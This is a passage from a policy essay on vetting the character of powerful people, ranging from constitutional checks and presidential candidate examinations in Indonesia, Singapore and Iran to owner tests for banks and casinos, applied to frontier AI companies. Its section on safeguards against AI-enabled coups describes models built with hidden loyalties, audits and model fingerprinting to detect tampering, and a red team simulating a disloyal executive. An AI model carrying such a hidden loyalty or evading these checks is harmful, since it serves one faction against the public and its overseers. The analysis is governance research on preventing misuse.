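If it is so hard to learn what leaders are like, it may be better to limit how much their character matters. James Madison made the classic case for this in Federalist No. 51, one of the essays written in 1787 and 1788 to support ratifying the US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and since the people who govern aren't angels either, a government has to be made to control itself. Madison considered elections the main control but thought experience had shown the need for others. He proposed dividing power between branches and giving the people in each the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. Under this arrangement, a senator who defends the Senate's power out of vanity still helps check the other branches.

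Madison also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. A controlling owner who picks the directors, or a president who picks the investigators, breaks that rule.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. He wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". He thought rulers had rarely been better than average, morally or intellectually, and had often been worse, so it was sensible to prepare for bad ones while hoping for good ones. He also distrusted using institutions to select the best people, because those in authority tend to favour people who obey them.

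Popper valued democracy most for the power to remove a government without bloodshed. His argument is a strong one against relying on a personality screen, which will always miss some people and can't show what power will do to the rest. It is a weaker argument against using a screen in addition to the power of removal, because removal can come too late.

Forethought's proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups are in the spirit of Madison and Popper. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or build a hidden loyalty into another model. No individual could command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies would buy their systems from several independent developers.

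Other measures would make these rules hard to evade. Outside auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, with access to the models' inner workings, training data and ideally the training code. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review every piece of code. Nobody, including the chief executive, could use a model without its safeguards unless others approved or the system kept a record. A company could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places and use it to check later that no one had altered the model. A designated team would try to get around these measures, as a disloyal executive might.

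Forethought also wants more people to know what the most capable systems can do and to have access to them. Companies would tell officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts about new capabilities and the companies' internal use of them. AI systems would alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup. Because terrorists could misuse some of these abilities, Forethought would restrict military capabilities to several government bodies and share skills such as political strategy widely.

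Rules that require extra approvals or forbid helping with coups can be applied without diagnosing the chief executive. They would restrain a sadist, a decent person corrupted by power, and an idealist who felt sure that only they could be trusted. They also spare harmless people the stigma of failing a personality test. However, extra approvals slow research down, and a rule against helping with coups is hard to write. For example, it would have to allow legal lobbying, and looking for a security flaw to repair it is much the same work as looking for one to exploit.

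The safeguards avoid having to measure character, but someone still needs the power to impose them. A founder who can decline an examination can often decline an audit too. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that no one person could cancel some of them, such as government oversight. Others would be awkward to drop once a company had explained publicly why it needed them. Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree early. None can be sure of winning a struggle for control, so each gains from rules that stop the others.

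People still have to run the safeguards. An auditor can take a bribe to overlook a hidden loyalty, and a security officer can approve access because the chief executive sounds impatient. Popper wrote in the same book, "Institutions are like fortresses. They must be well designed and manned." Madison also saw the need for good people. In the 57th Federalist paper, he ranked finding wise and virtuous rulers as the first aim of a constitution, ahead of keeping them virtuous in office.

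The Air Force uses both approaches for its missiles. Two officers have to act together to launch, and each has passed the personnel reliability programme. Suppose an AI company similarly required two employees to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and that 5% of employees would approve an improper use. If the pair were chosen at random, both would be willing about once in 400 cases, or about once in 2,100 with the mediocre screen from the earlier example. The improvement disappears if the chief executive can choose which two employees to ask.

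## Countries that examine candidates for president

Indonesia gives every presidential candidate a personality test, and a bad enough result can keep a candidate off the ballot. Such a rule would probably take a constitutional amendment in the United States, but Indonesia's constitution requires candidates to be mentally and physically capable of doing the job. Indonesia is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that nobody can screen a head of state. Singapore and Iran also judge the character of people who want to be president, but neither uses a personality test.

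### What Indonesian candidates go through

Indonesia's 2017 election law sets out a procedure for applying the constitutional requirement. Candidates for president and vice president, who run in pairs, must be mentally and physically able to carry out their duties and free of drug abuse. A party that registers a pair must submit health certificates from a government hospital chosen by the General Elections Commission (KPU). Candidates must also sign a statement that they will take the examination and accept the result, according to KPU's *Peraturan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 19 Tahun 2023* (2023).

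The rules for Indonesia's most recent presidential election, in February 2024, are in KPU's *Pedoman Teknis Pemeriksaan Kesehatan Bakal Calon Presiden dan Wakil Presiden* (2023) and an amendment, *Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1387 Tahun 2023* (2023). Doctors put the candidates on a treadmill, scan their brains and check their lungs, eyes, ears and teeth. The mental examination takes 270 minutes, nearly half of the roughly nine and a half hours scheduled for a man.

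Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists carry out the mental part. They use structured interviews to look for psychosis and other major disorders, and in another interview they test candidates' judgement with imagined situations. Written tests of intelligence and personality include the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that clinicians use to help diagnose mental disorders. Candidates for governor, regent and mayor take it too. VOI's *Khofifah-Emil Rampung Undergoes Health Tests For The East Java Gubernatorial Election* (2024) reports that one pair of candidates spent almost six hours on the mental tests and answered 600 written questions.

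The MMPI is a fairly sensible choice. Some of its scales detect people who present themselves too favourably, and one of the original scales measures what its designers called psychopathic deviance. But it has no scale for Machiavellianism or sadism, and KPU's rules set no cut-off score.

The rules list 22 kinds of health problem, including personality disorder and "potential" personality disorder. A potential disorder is a lasting, inflexible pattern of behaviour that would cause real trouble in the person's work or social life under stress. As written, this comes close to a true personality screen, though the definition is broad enough to cover many politicians.

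KPU's examination would probably miss many of the people Althaus and Baumann worry about. KPU's definition of personality disorder requires impaired functioning or personal distress, and a callous politician with a successful career may show neither. The general standard is whether candidates can observe, analyse, make decisions and communicate, all of which a skilled manipulator can do.

If the examiners find even one incapacity, whether physical, mental or drug-related, they declare the candidate unfit. The result is final, and a candidate can't challenge it with a second opinion from other doctors. KPU then gives the party 14 days to name a new pair, who must take the same examination. The party's supporters therefore still have someone to vote for, which partly answers the objection that screening overrules voters.

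*Fitness tests for candidates in Jakarta* (Go, 2004) reported that Indonesia's election commission (KPU) would keep the details of the results confidential and give candidates only a pass or a fail. Voters therefore can't learn that a candidate barely passed, so the test does little to create the common knowledge that Althaus and Baumann hoped for.

Sitting presidents have also taken the examination. Megawati Sukarnoputri took it in May 2004, according to Go, and Joko Widodo took it in August 2018 before running for re-election, according to the Jakarta Post. Neither had a superior who could order an examination, but both had to take it to get on the ballot for another term. KPU's rules require no further checks during a president's five-year term, so a president who can't run again never has to be re-examined.

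### Abdurrahman Wahid's eyesight

Abdurrahman Wahid, a Muslim cleric widely known as Gus Dur, is the only presidential candidate Indonesia's examination has kept off the ballot. He became president in 1999, but the country's highest assembly removed him in July 2001 and replaced him with his vice president, Megawati. Both wanted to run in the country's first direct presidential election in 2004. Wahid had had two strokes, was nearly blind and needed help walking and reading.

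KPU issued the detailed medical rules on 22 April 2004, four days before the first examinations. Under KPU's *Technical Guidance for the Evaluation of the Mental and Physical Competence* (2004), candidates failed if their corrected distance vision was worse than 6/18, meaning they couldn't make out at six metres what a normal eye can see at eighteen. The rules already included the MMPI and listed "personality complex" as a ground for failure. But when KPU disqualified Wahid on 22 May, it cited his health, particularly his poor vision, according to Jakarta Post's *Gus Dur rejects peaceful settlement* (2004).

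The Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court had both rejected Wahid's challenges to the rule by the end of April, as Agence France Presse's *Gus Dur loses appeal against health ruling* (2004) reports. After his disqualification, the committee that supervised the election said it had no authority to put him back on the list of candidates. He then sued KPU, the health ministry and the Indonesian Doctors Association for $110 million, accusing them of discriminating against a disabled person, and refused a judge's suggestion that he settle.

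Wahid's supporters said the tests existed only to stop him. They had some grounds for suspicion, since he had already governed the country with very poor eyesight, and the sitting president, whose government included the health ministry, was one of his opponents. His party also claimed that, while drafting the election law, the parties had agreed not to require a university degree, so that Megawati could run, and to keep the health requirement loose enough for Wahid. The Jakarta Post's *PKB leaks parties' past political deal* (2004) gives only the party's side, but if it is accurate, politicians were adjusting the requirements for candidates to suit particular people.

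There is also a good case that the process was fair. The vision threshold applied to everyone, the doctors' association had proposed the examiners, and two courts upheld the health requirement. Wahid was also almost blind. But because his eyesight was public knowledge, whoever chose the threshold had in effect decided before the examination whether he could run, and nobody would have needed to falsify a result to exclude him.

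Indonesia's 2023 regulation softened the rule by making an exception for disabled people who can do the job, so a candidate like Wahid would now have a much stronger case.

### The army hospital in 2023

All three pairs of candidates passed the examination for the 2024 election. Abdurrahman (2023), in *KPU Declares Running Presidential Candidates Pass Medical Check Up*, reports that Lieutenant General Budi Sulistya, who headed the army's central hospital in Jakarta, handed the results to KPU's chairman on 27 October. KPU published no medical details. Prabowo Subianto, then the defence minister, won the election.

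Indonesia's rules include some protection against biased examiners. The election commission (KPU) asks the health ministry to recommend three hospitals and chooses one, and the head of that hospital appoints the examiners. No examiner may belong to a political party or be a candidate's own doctor. But the health minister serves the president, who also names the team that draws up a shortlist of possible KPU commissioners, although parliament chooses the commissioners from it.

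The doctors' association had a large part in the examination in earlier elections but was not involved in the preparations for 2024. On 18 October 2023, three days before the first pair's tests, its chairman said KPU had still not invited it to take part, according to VOI's *IDI*. A former chairman, Zaenal Abidin, argued that KPU could calm fears of bias by letting professional organisations choose the examiners. The association has its own interests, and Wahid sued it. But its members elect its leaders, whereas the head of the army hospital is a serving general.

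As defence minister, Prabowo had some authority over the organisation that examined him. The armed forces answer to the president when they deploy, but the defence ministry coordinates their policy and administrative support, under the presidential regulation *Perpres No 66 Tahun 2019* (2019). Prabowo did not command the hospital directly, since it belongs to the army, which has its own chief of staff. Ministers could stay in office while they ran if they had permission from the president, Joko Widodo, whose son Gibran Rakabuming Raka was Prabowo's running mate. One of Prabowo's opponents, the vice-presidential candidate Mahfud Md, was the minister who coordinated security policy, including the work of the defence ministry.

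VOI's *Examination Process According To Rules, Bawaslu Tak Ragukan Netrality Team* reports that the chairman of Indonesia's election supervisory body had no doubts about the army hospital doctors' neutrality, partly because soldiers and police officers can't vote or stand in elections. This reasoning is not very convincing, because an officer who can't vote may still care about promotion. Megawati had an even closer connection to her examiners, since she was the sitting president and commander-in-chief when she took her tests at the same hospital.

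None of this shows that anyone influenced a result. If the government had wanted to use the 2023 examination for political ends, the obvious way would have been to fail Anies Baswedan or Ganjar Pranowo, Prabowo's two rivals, but both passed.

No Indonesian presidential candidate is known to have failed on personality. Twenty-three people took the tests between 2004 and 2023, including candidates for vice president. If the test were as good as the invented screen in the earlier example, and dangerous people were as common as in that example, about two of the 23 would be expected to fail, and there would be about a 16% chance that none did. The absence of known failures is therefore only weak evidence that the Indonesian test is more lenient than the invented screen. Parties may also avoid nominating people they expect to fail, in which case the test does some good that the results don't show.

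### Petitions for stricter tests

In 2025 Muhammad Hudaya Muniib, an Indonesian citizen, asked the Constitutional Court to fault the election law for not requiring presidential candidates to meet academic standards or take psychological, IQ and English tests. KPU already requires psychological and intelligence tests, but it could drop them from its rules without a change in the law. *Petitioner of Presidential Candidates Competence Review Fails to Attend Hearing* (Pujianti, 2025) reports that Muniib did not appear on 19 March, so the justices closed the hearing.

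In August of that year, four lawyers argued that citizens have a right to vice-presidential candidates who are mentally and physically capable. A justice warned them that the court might dismiss the petition because of its wording, according to MKRI's *Advocates Petition for Vision and Cognitive Competence in VP Candidates* (2025). In January 2026 another citizen asked the court to require officials to check whether candidates meet the legal requirements. At the first hearing, a justice told him to explain how the law had harmed him, according to MKRI's *Election Law Review* (2026). None of the three hearings reached the question of whether a stricter test would be a good idea.

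The 2026 petition did identify a real weakness. Besides being healthy, a candidate must never have committed a "disgraceful act", which sounds like a test of character. The main evidence KPU requires is a statement signed by the candidate, which a dishonest candidate would presumably also sign.

The lawyers' petition concerned the rule that candidates must be at least 40. In October 2023, the Constitutional Court had created an exception for younger people who had held elected office, just in time for Gibran, a 36-year-old mayor, to run. The chief justice was Gibran's uncle by marriage. An ethics panel removed him as chief justice three weeks later, but the ruling stood. An age limit is about as objective as a requirement can be, but a leader's relatives could still influence how it applied.

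### Singapore vets the less powerful office

Singapore's constitution requires candidates for president to satisfy the Presidential Elections Committee that they are people of "integrity, good character and reputation". They must also have held a specified senior public post or run a large company. In the usual route for company heads, the firm needs an average of at least 500 million Singapore dollars in shareholders' equity. The heads of the Public Service Commission and the corporate regulator sit on the six-member committee automatically, and the chief justice, the prime minister and the chairs of two advisory councils choose one member each.

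The committee judges people by their record and doesn't give them a personality test. That may be an advantage, since a long career is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. It approved four of six applicants in 2011, one of five in 2017 and three of six in 2023. Only members of the Malay community could stand in 2017, and Halimah Yacob, the one applicant approved, became president without a vote. Most of the known rejections in recent elections involved the experience requirement, which is much easier to check than character.

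In 1993 the committee turned down the opposition politician J.B. Jeyaretnam on grounds that included his character. He had gone to prison in 1986 over his party's accounts. In 1988 the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court of appeal in such matters, restored his right to practise law and said he had suffered a "grievous injustice". It had no power to overturn the convictions. A committee that judges candidates by their records relies on the people who made those records, who in this case included prosecutors working for a government he opposed.

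The constitution bars the courts from reviewing the committee's decisions on these criteria. The bigger limitation for screening powerful leaders is that Singapore's president is largely ceremonial, apart from a veto over some spending and senior appointments. The prime minister runs the government, and no committee has to certify the prime minister's character. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, whose term as president runs until 2029, had to pass this test, but Lawrence Wong did not have to pass it to become prime minister in 2024.

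### Iran's Guardian Council

Iran has the strictest of the three systems. Its constitution requires a president to be trustworthy and pious and to have a good record, among other things, and the Guardian Council decides who qualifies. The Supreme Leader, the most powerful person in the country, appoints six clerics to the twelve-member council. Parliament elects the other six members, all lawyers, from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Supreme Leader also appoints.

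Iran's Guardian Council approved 6 of the 1,636 people who registered for the presidential election of 2017, 7 of 592 in 2021 and 6 of 80 in 2024. These rates make the council look stricter than it is, because many registrants have no serious chance and some register for attention. Tighter rules on who may register explain part of the drop in registrations.

In 2013 the Guardian Council barred Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president and one of the founders of the Islamic Republic. It has repeatedly barred Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, another former president, and in 2021 and 2024 it barred Ali Larijani, who had been speaker of parliament for twelve years. Some of these men may have had serious faults of character. But the council had approved all three for earlier presidential elections, and since personality changes much more slowly than political favour, it probably rejected them later for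 political reasons.

In 2005 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, asked the Guardian Council to reconsider two reformist candidates it had rejected. It let them run, which showed that his opinion counted for more than the council's. When Ebrahim Raisi registered for the 2021 election, which he won, he was head of the judiciary, the official who proposes half of the council's members.

Iran's Guardian Council doesn't examine the Supreme Leader. A body of elected clerics, the Assembly of Experts, chooses the leader and can dismiss one who is unfit. But the Guardian Council decides who may stand for the assembly, so the leader's appointees screen the only people who can remove him. In 2024 the council barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had been a member of the assembly for more than two decades.

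### The value of controlling the examiners

| Country | Who chooses the examiners | Result | Who escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | The head of a government hospital that KPU selects | One known failure since 2004, over eyesight | A president between elections |
| Singapore | The chief justice, the prime minister and the heads of several public bodies | 3 of 6 applicants approved in 2023 | The prime minister |
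| Iran | The Supreme Leader, directly or through the head of the judiciary | 6 of 80 approved in 2024 | The Supreme Leader |

These countries show that a law can require future heads of state to pass an examination. Indonesia has done this in five elections without much disruption, and it also tests sitting presidents who want another term.

A lack of power is harder to overcome. In Iran, the person with the most power controls the screening and doesn't have to undergo it. Indonesia is more hopeful because several institutions help choose the examiners, but some of these institutions answer to a president who may be a candidate or a candidate's father.

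A stricter screen also gives politicians more reason to try to control it. Indonesia's mental examination has apparently never excluded a presidential candidate, so a politician would gain little by controlling it. If it started to fail one candidate in ten, politicians would want allies on the panel and a definition of "potential personality disorder" that suited them. Dark traits would be easier to misuse this way than eyesight, because a rival rejected for lacking empathy has no test as objective as an eye chart to dispute the result.

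Some precautions would make abuse harder. KPU amended its 2023 rules at the examining team's suggestion, only two days before the first examination. One of the changes added psychiatrists to the team that assesses mental health, which was probably an improvement. But a country could settle such rules years in advance, before anyone knows who will run. It could also allow an appeal to a second panel, or let each large party name one examiner and require nearly all of them to agree before they bar anyone. A candidate could not easily blame a plot if their own party's examiner had voted to exclude them. However, such a panel would seldom bar anyone, because one loyal examiner could protect a dangerous candidate.

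Indonesia's rule on replacements also reduces the incentive to misuse the test, since a rival party can still compete after its candidate is disqualified. The rule helps less when a party depends on one person, as with Wahid, who had founded his party.

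## Laws that vet the owners of banks, brokers, casinos and defence contractors

Anyone who wants to control a bank in the United States or the European Union needs a regulator's consent, and the regulator looks into the buyer's past before giving it. Similar rules cover the owners of brokerage firms, casinos and companies that do secret work for the government. Regulators often call this check a fit-and-proper test, and it examines the honesty, record, competence and finances of a person who will run or own a regulated firm.

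These tests avoid the problem of directors who depend on the owner's votes, because the owner doesn't appoint the regulator and needs its permission to do business. Founders have to pass too. Someone who starts an American bank normally needs deposit insurance, and the federal insurer must by law consider the "general character and fitness" of the bank's management before granting it. So regulators can refuse founders in these industries, but nobody can refuse AI founders, because no such law covers AI.

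| Industry | Ownership that triggers the check | Who decides | What refusal means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US banks | 25% of a class of voting shares, often 10% | The bank's federal regulator | The buyer may not take control |
| EU banks | 10% of the shares or votes, or significant influence | The European Central Bank in the euro area | The buyer may not acquire the stake |
| US brokerage firms | 25% of the equity | FINRA, the industry's self-regulator | The firm reverses the deal, reapplies or closes |
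| Nevada casinos | Over 10% of a listed company's voting shares, or less if regulators ask | The Nevada Gaming Commission | The owner loses votes and dividends and must give up the shares |
| US contractors with classified work | No fixed share for Americans | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | The owner stays out of classified work, or the company gets none |

### Buying a bank

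The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 requires anyone who wants to buy control of a bank to give its federal regulator 60 days' notice. A buyer has control if they hold at least 25% of the votes or can direct the bank's management or policies. Regulators presume that a 10% stake gives control if the bank's shares are publicly registered or nobody else owns more, although the buyer can try to prove otherwise. People who act together count as one buyer.

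The notice must cover the buyer's business history, any criminal charges or convictions, pending lawsuits, five years of personal finances and the source of the money. The regulator must then investigate. It can refuse if the buyer's "competence, experience, or integrity" suggests that control would harm depositors or the public, or if the buyer withheld information. A rejected buyer can demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court, which will overturn the findings only if they were arbitrary or the regulator didn't follow the required procedure. Formal refusals are rare because buyers tend to withdraw once officials hint at problems.

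A buyer can also hide behind other people. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a Washington banking company, later called First American, after assurances that the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) would not control it. Several of the investors were fronts for BCCI, which was running an enormous fraud. The Federal Reserve did not order BCCI to give up its interest until March 1991.

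The EU's rules on "qualifying holdings" apply to stakes in a bank starting at 10%, and a buyer needs fresh approval to pass 20%, 30% or 50%. Supervisors usually have 60 working days to assess the buyer's reputation and finances, the reputation and experience of the people who would run the bank, and any suspicion of money laundering. EU law also lets supervisors suspend the votes attached to an existing owner's shares if the owner's influence is likely to harm the sound management of the bank.

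A test of an owner's character can be hard to apply to someone who already has the shares. Fininvest, the family holding company of former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi, owned about 30% of Mediolanum, a financial group. In 2013 Italy's highest court upheld Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud. The next year the Bank of Italy ordered Fininvest to sell everything above 9.99%, because he no longer met the requirement of good repute. An Italian court cancelled the order in 2016, ruling that Fininvest had acquired the stake before the rule took effect.

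Mediolanum had meanwhile merged into its own banking subsidiary. The European Central Bank treated Fininvest's shares in the merged bank as a new acquisition and refused to approve it in October 2016. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that refusal in September 2024, 15 months after Berlusconi died, because Fininvest had held the stake all along. After ten years of litigation, Fininvest still had its shares, even though nobody disputed that the rules were meant to cover convictions like Berlusconi's.

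### FINRA's quarter-owners

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A firm must apply for FINRA's approval 30 days before a deal that would leave one person or company with at least 25% of its equity. The firm may complete the deal before FINRA decides, but FINRA can restrict its business in the meantime. If FINRA refuses and any appeals fail, the firm has 60 days to reverse the deal, submit a new application or give up its registration.

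FINRA looks at the disciplinary history of the firm and the people connected with it, at customers' claims and unpaid arbitration awards, and at whether the firm has enough capital and proper supervision. Some facts, such as a felony conviction in the past ten years, disqualify a person from the industry unless FINRA makes an exception. A firm that is refused can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

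### Nevada and the Wynn Resorts shareholders

Nevada's test for casino owners is the most intrusive of the five. Owners must prove their "good character, honesty and integrity". State agents examine their finances, criminal record, reputation, habits and associates, and the applicant pays for the investigation. A three-member board makes a recommendation, and a five-member commission decides. Courts generally can't review a refusal.

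The commission can find a shareholder unsuitable just for ignoring an order to apply, so refusing to be examined does not protect them. The company then must not pay that shareholder dividends or let them vote, and must try to recover the shares, by buying them if necessary. Big funds that hold shares purely as an investment can get a waiver.

Steve Wynn, the founder of Wynn Resorts, had held Nevada licences for decades. In January 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. Regulators in Nevada and Massachusetts began to investigate. He resigned as chairman and chief executive within two weeks and sold his shares, about 12% of the company, in March. No regulator had ordered the sale, but the company's licences were worth far more to the other shareholders than keeping him. In 2023 he agreed to pay $10 million and stay out of Nevada's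 casino industry, without admitting wrongdoing.

If the accusations were true, the conduct had been missed or ignored through decades of suitability checks. The checks still mattered because someone had the power to act on the accusations once they were public.

Wynn Resorts had earlier used the same idea against its largest shareholder, Kazuo Okada. Its charter let it buy out anyone whose ownership might endanger its licences. In February 2012, after an investigator hired by the company reported that Okada had given improper benefits to gambling officials in the Philippines, the directors declared him unsuitable. They took his stake of about 20% in exchange for a promissory note worth roughly 30% less than the market price. Okada denied the accusations and had been fighting with Steve Wynn over control of the company. Wynn Resorts paid about $2.4 billion to settle the dispute in 2018. A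 company can write a suitability test for owners into its own charter, but one owner may be able to use it against another.

### Keeping a contractor's owner out of the room

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must clear an American company before the company can work with classified information. The company's senior manager, the chairman of its board and two security officials need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. Other directors, officers and owners who could influence the work must either get a clearance or be excluded, which means the board formally records that the person doesn't need classified information, won't receive it and can't harm the company's classified work.

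The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Elon Musk had a top-secret clearance but no access to some of SpaceX's most secret programmes, and that the company's lawyers had advised against seeking a higher clearance because of the questions he would face. Musk remained SpaceX's controlling owner without that access.

The rules are tougher on foreign owners. A contractor must disclose any foreign stake of 5% or more. If a foreign owner could control the company, the agency can require a proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens approved by the agency vote the owner's shares. The owner still receives the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company. DRS, an American defence firm that Italy's Leonardo bought in 2008, has operated under such an agreement.

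A proxy agreement takes away control without taking away wealth. It also doesn't require proof that the owner has done anything wrong.

### Records instead of traits

Under these laws, regulators do not routinely give owners personality tests. They check whether the person has broken the law, told regulators the truth, run this kind of business competently and got the money from a legitimate source. Dark traits matter only if they have left evidence. A manipulative owner who has cheated several partners has probably been sued, but a more careful one may have no record of misconduct.

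The rules for defence contractors come closest to personality screening, because officials deciding on a clearance can consult a psychologist if something in the file suggests a disorder. American nuclear power plants go further. Their workers need a psychological assessment, including a standardised test, before they may enter sensitive areas unescorted, but owning a plant does not require one.

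Vetting laws rely on records partly because records hold up in court. When an owner has a fraud conviction, a prosecutor has already proved the offence to a high standard, after the accused had a chance to answer. The regulator only has to explain why fraud matters in a banker. A trait score is an opinion from the regulator's expert about what someone might do, and a rich owner can hire other experts to dispute it. Most people who fail a screen may well be harmless, as in the earlier invented example, and the owner's lawyer could point this out in court. There are also too few owners of AI companies to show that high scorers among them behave worse.

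Disability law is another obstacle. Rent-A-Center, an American furniture and appliance rental chain, used the MMPI to decide on promotions. This is the same questionnaire that Indonesia gives its candidates. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI is a medical examination because it can reveal mental illness, and that using it to decide on promotions broke the Americans with Disabilities Act. The case was about employees, and different parts of the law apply to government licences, but a regulator who gave owners the MMPI could expect a similar argument.

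A regulator could learn more about an owner's character without a personality score by collecting evidence of the conduct that dark traits tend to produce. Investigators could ask former employees under oath whether the owner punished people who raised safety concerns, and ask former directors whether the owner lied to them. In 2018 the SEC accused Musk of misleading Tesla's investors. He settled without admitting the allegation, paid $20 million and gave up the company's chairmanship for three years. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, although a law firm that reviewed the matter later concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. A bank regulator would want to hear about both episodes, even though neither man would necessarily fail an honesty test.

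### What the 2026 proposals would check

The main American proposals of 2026 for overseeing frontier AI (the most capable models at any time) include thorough checks on models but almost none on the developers' owners. The weakest is President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models, and it contains no check on who owns or runs the developer.

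*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggests a standards body modelled on FINRA. This proposal has the most obvious connection to owner tests. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

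Hassabis's proposal borrows FINRA's structure but leaves out its rule on owners, under which FINRA examines anyone who acquires a quarter of a brokerage firm. The proposal mentions checking people only once, when it lists "vetting key personnel" among the good practices that companies would "be encouraged to adopt". The company would do the vetting, so a founder would presumably decide whether to count themselves as key personnel.

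Anthropic chief executive Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to aircraft and proposes letting the government block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can block unsafe aircraft. But aviation law also covers the people who own and run airlines. When the Department of Transportation decides whether a new airline is fit to operate, it reviews the managers and anyone with 10% or more of the votes, including any fraud or felony charges against them.

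Amodei worries about the people in charge. He writes that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually have. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company adopted voluntarily, and he doesn't propose that the law require such a trust.

Anthropic (2026) turned these ideas into a detailed proposal. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would have to name the officer responsible for its safety framework and protect its models against insiders as well as outsiders. The strictest checks on people would apply to outside evaluators, who might need a licence and would have to disclose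 their shareholdings, funding, jobs and board seats to prove they were independent.

One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards against political favouritism would seem to prevent an owner test. It would bar the agency from treating any developer better or worse on grounds unrelated to its models' evaluations or dangerous capabilities, and an owner's fraud conviction would be such a ground.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes a little closer, because it would have independent auditors review developers' "governance structures" every year. An auditor could at least report that nobody can dismiss the chief executive, but could not act on it. The government's evaluators could recommend changes to a model but not block it. Khan (2026), in a critical commentary with the same title, adds that developers could release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline.

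*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organisations, which a new Commerce official would license, according to a summary of the July version from Trahan's office (2026). As with Anthropic's framework, those who check the AI would need a licence, but none of these summaries mentions a licence for its owners.

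### Which permission an owner could lose

An owner test works only if the owner has something to lose. Wynn left his company because casinos can't operate without a licence. No statute requires American AI companies to get a licence, but the government has found other ways to hold back a model. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how, ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it broadly only after officials agreed. By August, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the administration was regularly blocking releases on criteria it had not specified.

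The government can already hurt an AI company badly, but the route it uses would make a poor basis for an owner test because nobody outside knows the rules. A formal licence would be better. It would need to cover training and internal use of the most capable models as well as releases, as the SAFE AI Act does for testing. The chief executive in the OpenBrain story did his damage with a model that the company used internally, so a ban on selling it would not have stopped him.

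The threshold for owners needs similar care because AI companies have unusual share structures. FINRA's 25% test is based on equity, so it would not cover Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through shares with extra votes. A test based on votes would cover him and Musk. Page and Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so at least one of them must have more than a quarter, and a rule about people who act together would cover the other.

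Anthropic is harder to cover because the founders' votes work out at about 7% for each of the seven. Even a 10% threshold would miss them as individuals, so the law would have to treat them as a group. At OpenAI, the test would have to cover the directors of a foundation that has no owners. The simplest solution is probably the EU's, which covers anyone whose holding reaches a set percentage and anyone else with significant influence. The chief executive should also take the test, regardless of shareholding.

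### Founders who already have control

The people most likely to command powerful AI in the next few years already have their shares, so a law that tested only new acquisitions, like the American bank law, would exempt them all for life. Berlusconi's case suggests that lawmakers should not make the test depend on an acquisition at all. They could require everyone above the threshold to qualify by a set date and stay qualified, with a new review every few years or after a serious incident.

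Somebody also has to decide what happens to a founder who fails the screening. A forced sale may be feasible for a stake in a regional bank, but Musk's stake in SpaceX was worth about $740 billion at its public offering price. Nobody could buy a stake that large quickly, and trying to force the sale would hurt every other shareholder. The proxy agreement used for defence contractors looks much more practical. Independent people would vote the founder's shares and choose the directors, while the founder would keep the wealth.

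A founder who failed screening would also need to be kept away from sensitive systems and decisions. An exclusion order for AI could bar them from using models that lack safeguards, changing how the company trains models, or hiring and firing the security team. It would work better than a contractor's exclusion only if someone monitored it, because a founder whom the staff admire can still influence them informally.

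Founders would sue. They could argue that the government had taken their property without compensation, and that argument is stronger against a new law for an existing industry than against casino rules that investors knew about beforehand. Suspending founders' voting rights for a limited period, with a right to reapply, would be easier to defend than taking their shares. A test based on conduct would also be easier to defend than one based on personality.

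Such a test would intrude on private life, but some executives already accept that intrusion to get access to classified information. Hashim and colleagues mention that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, has a security clearance.

### Who would run the test

The regulator would have to be able to refuse one of the world's richest people. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then worked in the government for about four months, with influence over agencies that regulate his companies. All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will, so an owner who could not pressure the examiner might still be able to appeal to the president.

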